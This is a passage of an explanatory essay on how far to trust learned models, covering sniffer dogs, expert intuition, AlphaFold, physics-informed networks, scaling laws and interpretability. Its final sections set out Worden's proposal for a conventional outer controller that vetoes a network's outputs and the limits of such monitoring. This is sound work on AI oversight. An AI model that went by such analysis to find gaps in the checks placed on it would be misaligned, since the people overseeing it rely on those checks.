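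The tests themselves may also be weak. Wheetley hid the drugs for Aldo's exercises, so he knew where they were and could have cued the dog unintentionally. *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* warns that such cues can lead to improper searches. Harris's lawyers questioned whether Aldo's training had included enough blind tests, in which the handler doesn't know the answer, but they raised this too late for the Court to consider it. The UNC School of Government's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* adds that drug-dog training is apparently neither regulated nor standardised, so a certificate from one programme may mean much less than one from another.

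A dog's skill can also have surprising limits. *Canine Olfaction* describes a study of dogs that had learned to detect potassium chlorate, an ingredient of some explosives. Researchers tested them on four explosive mixtures that contained it, and 87 per cent of the dogs missed at least one. Success with the pure chemical was therefore weak evidence that a dog would detect a bomb containing it. A dog's performance also depends on its handler. In *Insights from the field*, one handler says that a gun fires the same way for anyone, but a dog won't give its full effort for a stranger. Aldo took his 120-hour course with another handler, so his later exercises with Wheetley were better evidence about the team that stopped Harris.

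### When expert intuition deserves trust

Human experts can talk about their decisions, but they often don't know how they make them. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes nurses who could tell which newborns were developing dangerous infections before blood tests did. At first the nurses couldn't say how they knew, but researchers identified the signs they had used by asking them about particular cases. A few of these signs were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

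Kahneman spent much of his career studying errors in intuitive judgement, while Klein studied its successes in people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but concluded that intuition can become skilled only if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the person has enough opportunity to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

A burning building usually shows some warning signs before it collapses, and a fire commander soon finds out whether she was right. By contrast, if public information reliably predicted a share's future price, the current price would already reflect it, so years of trading won't teach anyone to predict the future price. The same person can meet the conditions for one task but not another. Auditors, for instance, may be good at checking money owed to a company but much worse at spotting fraud. People also can't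 tell by introspection which of their intuitions are skilled, so an expert's confidence is a poor reason to believe her.

Plentiful feedback can still be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients would soon develop typhoid. His record would have made him look like an excellent diagnostician, but he was probably giving patients the disease, because he felt their tongues without washing his hands between examinations.

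These conditions also apply to learned models. A network can learn only from patterns that exist in its data, and it stays accurate only if those patterns persist. Its labels serve as feedback, and they can mislead it. Epic's sepsis model, for example, was misled by labels that partly reflected what doctors had already noticed. A network can also meet these conditions and still perform poorly, as can a nurse with many years of experience on a hospital ward.

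Algorithms can also succeed where human intuition is poor. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgement with formulas or other mechanical methods. The mechanical methods did better in 63 studies and the humans in 8, with no difference in the other 65. In another study, a researcher fitted a formula to the diagnoses of each of 29 clinicians. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because a formula always gives the same answer to the same case.

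Kahneman and Klein still think people should supervise algorithms. They say an algorithm needs a body of similar cases, a measurable outcome and a low risk that changing conditions will make it obsolete. People should keep checking that all three requirements are met, though they tend to become less watchful once an algorithm is making the decisions.

### Errors no person would make

Doctors can apply the results of a trial to new patients partly because people inherit nearly the same organs and chemistry from common ancestors. A drug that helps thousands of people will therefore probably help others. A child or someone with kidney disease may react differently, but biologists know many of the differences that matter. Human minds are also similar enough that people can often guess what mistakes a tired or inexperienced colleague will make, but they have much less basis for predicting how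 a neural network will behave.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, define a *strange error* as one caused by an input change that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and that would seem wildly wrong to anyone who knew the right answer. For example, researchers made tiny changes to a photograph of a panda. It still looked like a panda, but a network classified it as a gibbon with 99 per cent confidence. Strange errors can also occur without tampering, as with some ordinary photographs from the internet.

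Rathkopf and Heinrichs imagine an oncologist who is right in 950 of 1,000 cases and a model that is right in 990. They argue that a doctor doesn't necessarily have better reason to believe the model when the two disagree, because the number of errors doesn't show what kind of errors they are. The oncologist makes 50 errors and the model makes 10, so following the model would cause more harm overall if its errors were, on average, more than five times as harmful as the oncologist's.

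Testers can partly answer this objection by measuring harm as well as counting errors. But an ordinary test will probably miss a very rare disaster, so nobody will know what safeguard to install. Pharmacists, by contrast, know to check prescriptions for misplaced decimal points because people often make that mistake.

One possible remedy, from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, is to accept a model only if its answers can never be more than a set distance from the truth, where distance depends on how similar scientists judge things to be. Classifying a panda as a bear might be acceptable, but classifying it as a bus would not. Rathkopf and Heinrichs object that no finite number of tests can prove that a model will never exceed the limit, and that the rule might exclude accurate models in favour of less accurate ones with more familiar errors.

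Living things can also make unexpected errors, so their contrast with learned models is one of degree. Handlers might not have expected the dogs' failure to recognise potassium chlorate in a mixture, and few cardiologists expected a drug that steadied the heartbeat to kill people. Rathkopf and Heinrichs also accept that a model that only answers "disease" or "no disease" may have little room for strange errors, since a doctor might give either answer.

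### When every copy fails together

Unlike doctors, who all differ, copies of a trained network normally give the same answer to the same input. This makes testing more efficient, because the results for one copy apply to all of them. But an input that makes one copy fail will normally make the others fail too.

Suppose 100 hospitals each see one patient with an unusual kind of tumour. If each hospital has its own radiologist, with an independent 10 per cent chance of missing the tumour, about 10 patients will get the wrong diagnosis. If all the hospitals use the same network, with a 10 per cent chance that it can't recognise this kind of tumour, the expected number of misses is still 10, but the likely outcomes are either none or 100.

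A second opinion also loses its value when it comes from another copy of the network. Two independent radiologists would both miss the tumour 1 per cent of the time, while two copies of the network would both miss it 10 per cent of the time. Real radiologists, like separately written programs, are less independent than this. Once someone notices the fault, though, the network's developer can correct every copy at once, whereas 100 radiologists would each need to learn about it.

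### Is it a double standard to ask more of machines?

John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that critics of opaque algorithms apply a double standard. Durán and Jongsma write in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) that Zerilli's group rejects the assumptions that medical AI must be more transparent than human decision-makers and that human decisions can be inspected effectively.

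The evidence on intuition supports them. The nurses couldn't at first explain their judgements, and Kahneman and Klein say that researchers can't expect people to explain their decisions accurately. A doctor's explanation may be a sensible story she constructed afterwards. If hospitals accept such explanations from doctors, they have little reason to demand a complete account of a network's every calculation.

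But the same standard of justification can require different evidence. A hospital that hires a radiologist knows a lot about how people see, learn and get tired, and about what her qualifications usually mean. It has no such background knowledge about a new network, so it can reasonably require more explicit testing. This testing is also easier to do, because a network can read 10,000 old scans without a break. The double-standard argument is therefore a convincing objection to demanding explanations that people can't give either, but it doesn't show that a network and a doctor with equal scores deserve equal trust.

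Durán and Jongsma use computational reliabilism to defend opaque medical AI. They point out that a program meant to explain such a system may be just as opaque, so people would need a further reason to believe its explanation. But they add that good reason to believe an output doesn't by itself justify a doctor in acting on it.

One example is an algorithm that predicts which premature babies will develop sepsis. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once to be safe. Others would think it safer to wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and some of the babies would never become ill. A more transparent algorithm wouldn't settle the matter, because both groups could believe the prediction and still disagree about which risk is worse.

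Durán and Jongsma also compare AI with MRI scanners, which doctors use and take responsibility for using without fully understanding them. The comparison is a good reply to people who think nobody can be responsible for using an opaque device. It is a weaker argument for trusting such a device, because physicists and engineers understand how an MRI scanner makes an image and can work out when it will produce a false one. Doctors can rely on that knowledge, but no experts understand in the same way how a large network reaches a diagnosis.

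### AlphaFold and the shapes of proteins

Some parts of biology have no adequate theory to use instead of a learned model. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that usually folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Physicists know the laws that govern its atoms, but for most proteins nobody can calculate the folded shape from those laws accurately enough to be useful. Laboratories can measure the shape, for instance with X-rays, but this may take months or years. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the sequence of amino acids and from data about related proteins.

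The main reason to trust it comes from CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. The organisers choose proteins whose shapes laboratories have recently measured but not yet published. Teams submit predictions, and assessors compare them with the measurements. This is an unusually strict held-out test, since no developer can train on answers that aren't public.

The usual score is the average of four percentages: the shares of amino acids that the prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions. An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre, roughly the width of a small atom. If the four shares are 60, 85, 95 and 100 per cent, the score is

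(60 + 85 + 95 + 100)/4 = 85

In 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 across all targets and 87 in the hardest category. Scientists informally regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement.

AlphaFold also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates the prediction's accuracy at that point. In the human protein predictions that DeepMind released in 2021, 58 per cent of positions scored above 70, which DeepMind classes as confident, and 36 per cent scored above 90. A biologist can therefore use the high-scoring parts of a prediction and ignore the rest. The Dittus–Boelter formula, by contrast, comes with only a general warning about its error.

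### Where the confidence scores mislead

A high confidence score from AlphaFold is useful evidence but not a guarantee. In 2023, Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with X-ray data and found that about a tenth of the positions with very high confidence scores, above 90, were off by more than 2 ångströms. Such an error may not matter to someone who wants to know what family a protein belongs to, but it could mislead a chemist designing a drug to fit a small pocket.

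Some proteins can switch between two quite different shapes. Devlina Chakravarty, Lauren Porter and colleagues reported in 2024 that AlphaFold predicted both shapes for only one of seven such proteins outside its training data, even when they generated a very large number of predictions. The confidence scores didn't help, because they tended to be higher for predictions that lacked the second shape.

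A low confidence score from AlphaFold is ambiguous. Many proteins have stretches with no fixed shape, and AlphaFold often gives these low scores, so biologists use the scores to look for them. But a stretch can also score low because the model had too little information about it. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, sometimes predicts an ordered structure where the real protein has none, although it usually marks these parts as uncertain. It also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, but researchers have found that it may still place a molecule in its usual pocket after they alter the pocket so that the molecule should no longer fit.

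### Setting limits on a poorly understood target

CASP's blind tests can include only proteins whose shapes laboratories have managed to measure, and proteins that move little are easier to measure. The targets are therefore not a random sample of all proteins, and a median score of 92.4 is weak evidence of accuracy on proteins that move a lot or have no fixed shape.

Biologists can still find some of AlphaFold 2's limits without a complete theory of folding. The model gets much of its information from related proteins in other species. Positions that tend to change together during evolution are often close together in the folded shape. The model's accuracy drops sharply when fewer than about 30 related sequences are available. A biologist can count the sequences before using the prediction, and she knows why the number matters, much as an engineer knows why the Reynolds number matters for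 heat transfer in a pipe.

Software can also check a predicted structure against the rules of chemistry. For example, amino acids come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and natural proteins consist almost entirely of the left-handed form. In its developers' tests, AlphaFold 3 got the handedness of molecules wrong in 4.4 per cent of cases on one benchmark. Software can catch such mistakes even if nobody has measured the true shape, but it can't catch a wrong shape that obeys all the rules.

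The other option is to treat the prediction as a hypothesis. If AlphaFold places a particular amino acid where a protein binds another molecule, a laboratory can change that amino acid and see whether the binding weakens. If the prediction is wrong, the laboratory loses a few weeks of work. Giving patients a drug based on the prediction alone would be much riskier, so a drug designed with AlphaFold still has to go through the same trials as any other.

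None of these checks will reliably reveal a second shape that nobody suspects. Porter and a colleague estimated in 2018 that between 0.5 and 4 per cent of proteins with measured structures can switch shapes, but biologists had identified fewer than 100 such proteins, often by accident. Until biologists find more of them, nobody can say how many of AlphaFold's confident predictions show only one of a protein's two shapes.

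## Can theory be added to a learned model?

Nobody can calculate from physical laws how most proteins fold, so biologists rely on AlphaFold and check its predictions where they can. Many other learned models predict things that physicists understand well, such as how heat spreads through metal, and developers can build that understanding into the model. Researchers can also look for a theory of how networks learn, study the inside of a trained network, or impose limits that keep its use safe regardless of how it works. Each of these approaches gives an engineer some, but not all, of the reasons for trust that she has when she relies on a beam calculation.

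### Penalties and built-in laws

Suppose a pipe carries 10 litres of water a second and then splits in two. The flows *a* and *b* in the branches must add up to 10, but inaccurate meters read 6 and 5. A developer who wants a network to respect this law can add a penalty for breaking it, so that training minimises

(*a* − 6)² + (*b* − 5)² + λ(*a* + *b* − 10)²

The first two terms measure the misfit to the data, and λ sets the weight given to violations of the law. The best compromise still exceeds 10 litres by 1/(1 + 2λ), which is 0.33 litres when λ is 1 and 0.05 litres when λ is 10. A larger λ reduces the excess but never removes it.

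The developer could instead let the network predict only *a* and calculate *b* as 10 − *a*. The total is then exactly 10 whatever the network predicts, and the best fit to the meters is 5.5 and 4.5.

A *physics-informed neural network* is trained with penalties for violating physical equations. As Deshpande (2025) explains in *Learning Biomolecular Motion*, the penalties usually cover the governing equation and its boundary and initial conditions. Training applies them only at sample points, so the network may still violate the equations elsewhere.

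Building a law into a network guarantees only that its predictions obey that law, and the engineer still has to know that the law applies. Deshpande describes networks that learn a formula for a system's energy and derive its motion from the formula, so they conserve energy by construction. Such a network could still behave as if *g* were 12 m/s² instead of 9.81, which would give a 1 m pendulum a period of 1.8 s instead of 2.0 s. It would also predict that a real pendulum never stops, because it cannot account for energy lost to the air. Similarly, if the pipe leaks a litre a second at the junction, the true flows add up to 9 litres a second, and a network that forces them to add up to 10 must be wrong.

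### An experiment with a heated rod

*Development and Validation of a Physics-Guided Machine Learning Extrapolation Framework* (Yadav, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) tested these methods on a problem with an exact solution. In the example, a rod 1 m long starts at 20 °C. One end suddenly rises to 80 °C and stays there, while the other stays at 20 °C. The networks were trained on temperatures from 100 to 900 seconds after the change, then predicted earlier and later ones.

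Predicting earlier temperatures is harder because heat smooths out differences as it spreads. A fine temperature ripple with 20 half-waves along the rod fades by about a third between 90 and 100 seconds. Calculating backwards over that interval restores the ripple, but it also enlarges any error of the same shape by about half, whereas calculating forwards would shrink the error.

Two of the four networks were physics-informed. The other two were recurrent networks, which predicted the next set of temperatures from earlier ones without using the heat equation. In the table, R² is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than predicting the rod's average temperature.

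| Network | R² at 90 s | Average error at 90 s | R² at 910 s | Average error at 910 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-informed, penalties only | 0.604 | 3.5 °C | 0.969 | 1.7 °C |
| Physics-informed, modified | 0.9997 | 0.06 °C | 0.99995 | 0.06 °C |
| Recurrent, ordinary | 0.818 | 1.4 °C | 0.988 | 0.6 °C |
| Recurrent, modified | 0.983 | 0.4 °C | 0.999 | 0.2 °C |

The penalties alone did not produce a good prediction even 10 seconds outside the data, where the network did worse than one that had never used the equation. The modified version built in the temperatures at the ends by calculating

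temperature = 20 + 60*x* + *x*(1 − *x*)*N*

where *x* is the distance along the rod in metres and *N* is the network's output. The last term is zero at both ends, so the formula gives 20 °C and 80 °C there for any *N*. In the middle, an *N* of 1,000 would give an absurd 300 °C. The heat equation, which governs the middle, remained a penalty.

Yadav and colleagues also measured time on a logarithmic scale and introduced the earliest times gradually during training. They attribute the improvement to specific fixes, but they made all three changes at once, so we can't tell from the results how much each one helped. The modified network's training also included the rod's starting temperature and the heat equation at times before 100 seconds, so 90 seconds was outside the data but between the starting temperature and the earliest data. At 75 seconds, this network's R² fell to 0.959, while the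 modified recurrent network's was 0.980.

The recurrent network's improvement shows a simpler way to use theory. Heat penetrates a distance proportional to the square root of time, so Yadav and colleagues gave the network √time as an input instead of time. They also put more weight on errors near the ends and limited how far each step could change the prediction. Someone who doubts that a network will satisfy an equation can still use theory to choose its inputs, as engineers do with the Reynolds number.

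The paper's introduction describes adjusting the settings until the predictions matched the exact solution, but a later section says the solution was used only to check the predictions. If the introduction is right, the comparison was not a held-out test. The printed formula for the exact solution also gives the middle of the rod a starting temperature of −10 °C instead of 20 °C, which is probably a misprint.

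Even a flawless result would be evidence mostly about heat in a rod. The known equation gives a reason to expect good predictions outside the data, which a purely fitted model lacks. But the developer still needs evidence that the trained network obeys the equation and that the equation includes every effect that matters. Engineers can check the network against the exact solution only if they already have that solution, in which case they don't need the network.

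### Recommendations for scientific models

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) makes 16 recommendations for learned models that predict physical systems or speed up simulations of them. One is to state separately the conditions in which developers verify, calibrate, validate and use a model. The paper's example is a model of Greenland's ice.

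| Stage | What the model predicts |
|---|---|
| Verification | The whole state of an ice sheet in simple cases |
| Calibration | The surface speed of the Humboldt Glacier in steady conditions |
| Validation | How fast the line where the ice meets the sea floor moved over the past decade |
| Use | The change in the glacier's mass by 2100 |

The processes usually become more complicated and the data scarcer with each stage. Nobody can yet check the forecast for 2100 against measurements, so a good match to the past decade is only part of the case for believing it. Developers also have to estimate how much the uncertainty grows between the conditions in which the model was validated and those in which it will be used.

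Verification is harder for a neural network than for an ordinary simulation. With many finite element methods, halving the size of the pieces should cut the error to about a quarter, and a smaller improvement suggests a bug or pieces that are still too large. Most neural networks have no such known rate. Adding data or units may stop helping because the training gets stuck, even if the code is correct. Jakeman and colleagues consider a held-out test insufficient for verification because it doesn't show how the error changes with more data or a larger model. They recommend repeating the training with different data and random starts, and trying to recover a known answer from artificial data. Yadav's group reports only one score for each network at each time.

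Another gap is in estimating errors caused by the form of the model itself. Researchers have made some progress in estimating how wrong a simulation may be outside the data when it combines reliable equations with one uncertain fitted part. Jakeman and colleagues say that doing this for a purely learned model still needs significant research.

A review of 76 papers on solving the equations of fluid flow with machine learning gives a reason to be cautious about published successes. In 79 per cent of the papers, the claim to beat standard methods was based on a comparison with weak ones. Of 232 abstracts in the same review, about 95 per cent reported only positive results.

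### A mechanics of learning

There is no equivalent of the heat equation to build into networks for language or photographs, but there might still be a theory of how training produces these networks. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that such a theory is emerging, and they call it *learning mechanics*. It would describe how a network's parameters change during training, as ordinary mechanics describes how bodies move under forces.

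Worden thinks a workable theory of a large network is impossible because it would have to list billions of connection strengths. Simon and colleagues hope for a less detailed theory that predicts a network's overall behaviour, just as physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following each molecule. They offer five lines of evidence, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Line of evidence | Example in networks | Counterpart in physics |
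|---|---|---|
| Cases that researchers can solve exactly | Networks whose layers only multiply and add | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinitely many units in each layer | A gas of infinitely many molecules |
| Simple laws found by measurement | Error falls steadily as networks grow | Boyle's law for gases |
| Training settings that researchers can study separately | A step size chosen on a small network also suits a wide one, with the right scaling | The Reynolds number |
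| Behaviour common to different networks | Image generators of different designs make nearly identical pictures from the same random input | Different materials that behave alike near a change of phase |

The simplest solvable case multiplies its input by two adjustable numbers, *w*₁ and *w*₂, and learns from data in which the output is *s* times the input. If *w*₁ and *w*₂ start equal and training proceeds in very small steps, their product *a* changes at the rate

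d*a*/d*t* = 2*a*(*s* − *a*)

When *a* starts at 0.01, it takes 0.95 units of time to get halfway to *s* = 3 for a strong pattern, and 2.3 units to get halfway to *s* = 1 for a weak one. Under suitable starting conditions, larger networks of this kind also learn the strongest patterns first, and Simon and colleagues report similar behaviour in more realistic networks. This may help explain shortcuts. If snow is a stronger clue than the shape of an animal's head, a network may learn to rely on the snow first.

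Other results concern training. Suppose the error forms a valley with curvature *h*, and each training step moves the network downhill by a step size η times the slope. Each step then multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − η*h*, so the steps overshoot by more and more if *h* is greater than 2/η. When each step uses all the training data, the curvature typically rises to about 2/η and stays there, and recent theory closely predicts the path of the parameters.

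Simon and colleagues want the finished theory to be "humble", with stated limits of validity like those of theories in physics. They expect learning mechanics to fail for many small or specially constructed networks. Such a theory could give developers grounds, which they now lack, for predicting which changes in size, data or training settings would make earlier experience irrelevant. But Simon and colleagues admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice.

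### A scaling law, worked through

The best-known empirical result in this field is the *scaling law*. Language models assign a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word), and their *loss* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability given to the word that actually came next. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that, with enough data and training, the loss falls with the number of parameters *N* roughly as

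loss ∝ *N*^−0.076

Increasing the number of parameters tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. A loss of 3.0 would fall to about 2.5, and the typical probability of the correct word would rise from 5 to 8 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many parameters.

A developer can use the law to decide whether a larger network is worth its cost. The law is an empirical rule like the Dittus–Boelter formula, with a few fitted numbers and a limited range. According to Simon and colleagues, nobody knows why the loss follows a power law. As of April 2026, no theory could reliably predict the exponent from the data and the network's design, though some recent work had made progress. Extending the law to a network ten times larger than any measured therefore means extrapolating a fitted curve, even if that curve has held over a wide range.

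The law also can't predict any particular answer. Suppose the old version of a model gave the correct dose of a rare drug a probability of 90 per cent, and the new version gives it 0.1 per cent. The loss on that one word rises from 0.1 to 6.9. Over a test of a million words, this raises the average loss by about 0.000007, which is too little to notice, and small improvements on common words would easily outweigh it.

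The comparison with a gas is least helpful here, because an engineer who relies on a gas cylinder cares about the pressure, which is an average over an enormous number of molecules, while a patient cares about one answer. Simon and colleagues say they prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to guarantees about the worst case, so even a complete version of their theory might give the patient little more than a test score. It would help her more if it could predict the error on a particular kind of question, such as those about rare drugs.

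### Looking inside the trained network

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour in terms of its internal parts. Researchers record the *activations*, the numbers the network's units produce for a given input, and look for patterns that correspond to something people recognise. They often assume that a feature, such as ink on skin in a photograph, corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers. If two units produce 3 and 4, and the direction for ink is (0.6, 0.8), the strength of the feature is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

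A high value for the ink feature on inked pictures shows that the network contains information about ink, but not that it uses this information. Researchers can test whether it does by changing the activations and measuring how the answer changes. If removing the ink feature lowers the network's cancer scores on inked pictures and hardly affects its scores on other pictures, the network probably relies on ink.

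Small networks trained on clock arithmetic show what a fuller explanation could look like. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Researchers have found that some networks solve such problems by treating numbers as angles. Nine hours is 270° and five hours is 150°. They add up to 420°, which is 60° past a full turn, or two o'clock. If a network works this way, changing its internal angle for 9 from 270° to 300° should change the answer from 2 to 3. An explanation that passes many such tests supports predictions about pairs of numbers that nobody has tried, much as knowing how a pocket calculator works does.

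That inference is safe only if the explanation covers everything that can affect the answer. A part of the network that has no effect on ordinary inputs might determine the answer on unusual ones. An explanation that accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the answers on familiar pictures may account for much less on pictures from a new camera, so researchers should predict the new results before they see them.

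Interpretability is therefore better at finding faults than at ruling them out. If researchers find that a skin-cancer network relies on ink marks, they can predict from that one mechanism that it will underrate unmarked cancers. But they would have to understand every mechanism that matters to show that the network has no comparable fault.

Simon and colleagues describe the field as still largely qualitative, relying more on human judgement than on simple laws. They want learning mechanics to test the field's assumptions, including the idea that features correspond to directions and that only a few are active at a time. A 2026 study they cite, by Gröger and colleagues, shows why such tests matter. Earlier work had suggested that the internal patterns of capable networks become more alike, even when one network learns from pictures and another from text. Gröger's group found that this apparent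 agreement depends crucially on how researchers measure similarity. Anyone relying on such a finding should first check that it holds under another reasonable measure.

Understanding how a model works is also different from knowing that it is correct. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, use *interpretability* for understanding a model's structure and *explainability* for connecting that structure to knowledge of the subject. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with the wrong value for the gravitational constant. A researcher may also see which shapes activate part of an image network but be unable to connect them to anything in physics.

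Gambhir and colleagues think a fast learned substitute for a simulation can remain opaque if physicists understand where it is valid and how it fails. For example, they can test it in extreme cases where they already know the answer. This standard is sensible because the original simulation supplies the theory, but a network trained on photographs usually has no simulation behind it.

### Putting limits around the network

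The remaining approach does not require anyone to ever understand the network. Worden argues that a safety case should cover the whole system, which includes the network and an outer controller that can veto its output. The engineer then tries to show that the system is safe whatever the network does, as long as the controller works.

Suppose a learned controller flies an aircraft, and a simple conventional backup takes over if the aircraft gets too low for its descent rate. The aircraft is descending at 20 m/s. The backup needs one second to take over and can then reduce the descent rate by 5 m/s every second. The engineer has to assume the worst possible commands from the network during that first second, which in this aircraft would increase the descent rate by 3 m/s.

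1. During the delay, the aircraft loses 20 + 1.5 = 21.5 m and reaches a descent of 23 m/s.
2. While the backup stops the descent, it loses a further 23²/(2 × 5) = 52.9 m.

The backup must therefore take over at a height of at least 74.4 m, plus a margin for measurement errors. The calculation uses only mechanics and a few measurable properties of the aircraft, so it requires no knowledge of the network's training or its billions of parameters.

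This approach can also reduce testing. If the network causes a dangerous descent less than once in 1,000 hours, and the backup fails in fewer than one in a million of those cases, the aircraft hits the ground for this reason less than once in a billion hours. About 3,000 hours of testing without a dangerous descent could support the figure for the network. Testing the backup directly would take about 3 million trials, but the backup is simple, so theory can provide much of the evidence.

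The second figure has to apply to the situations the network creates. If the network dives mainly in rough air, where the backup can slow the descent by only 3 m/s every second, stopping takes about 110 m instead of 74 m. A failure rate measured in calm air would then be far too low. Separately written programs similarly fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

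The limit also protects people only from the danger it was designed for. It doesn't keep the aircraft away from other aircraft or ensure it has enough fuel. The engineer still needs to test how well the network does its job, because an aircraft whose backup takes over every few minutes may be safe but unable to complete a flight.

### What the outer controller has to know

The aircraft is an easy case because height measures the danger and mechanics predicts the consequences. Worden's main difficulty is that a controller can veto harmful outputs only if it has a valid model of their consequences. Established physics can supply much of this *world model* for a robot, but the controller of a language model that talks to people would also need to predict what they will believe, feel and do.

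Worden accepts that theories of human behaviour are much weaker than theories of physics. Their limits are vague and they often can't predict what a particular person will do. He suggests that a controller could use probabilities and block more outputs when uncertainty is high. Suppose it blocks anything that might have more than a 1 per cent chance of causing serious harm. If the best available theory puts the risk of a reply to a distressed user between 0.1 and 10 per cent, the controller has to block that reply, along with many harmless and helpful ones.

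Worden thinks that using another neural network as the controller would not solve the problem, because nobody would have a theory of that network either. He wants engineers to build the controller as conventional software, which would start with a narrow range of conversations and block whatever it can't interpret. But the software would have to turn ordinary language into exact statements about the world, which he calls a challenging research problem. For now, his proposal is more practical for machines with a few measurable dangers than for a general-purpose assistant.

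He also suggests using a network only to design things that people or simple programs can check. He asked several AI services for a program to calculate the area of a circle that crosses the *x*-axis at *a* and *b* and the *y*-axis at *c*, with an explanation of why it works. Most gave correct answers, but some programs were wrong and some explanations didn't match the programs. A correct solution is

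area = π[*Y*² + (*a* − *b*)²/4], where *Y* = (*c*² + *ab*)/2*c*

For *a* = 1, *b* = 7 and *c* = 7, *Y* is 4 and the area is 25π. Anyone can check that a circle of radius 5 centred at (4, 4) passes through all three points, and a few lines of algebra prove the general formula. The user can therefore trust the formula without relying on the network it came from.

Proof works well when people can state exactly what counts as correct. A proof can show that a program calculates the area of a circle, or that a controller keeps an aircraft above a certain height. To prove that a program will not harm its users, someone would first have to define harm precisely and supply a valid model of how the program could cause it.
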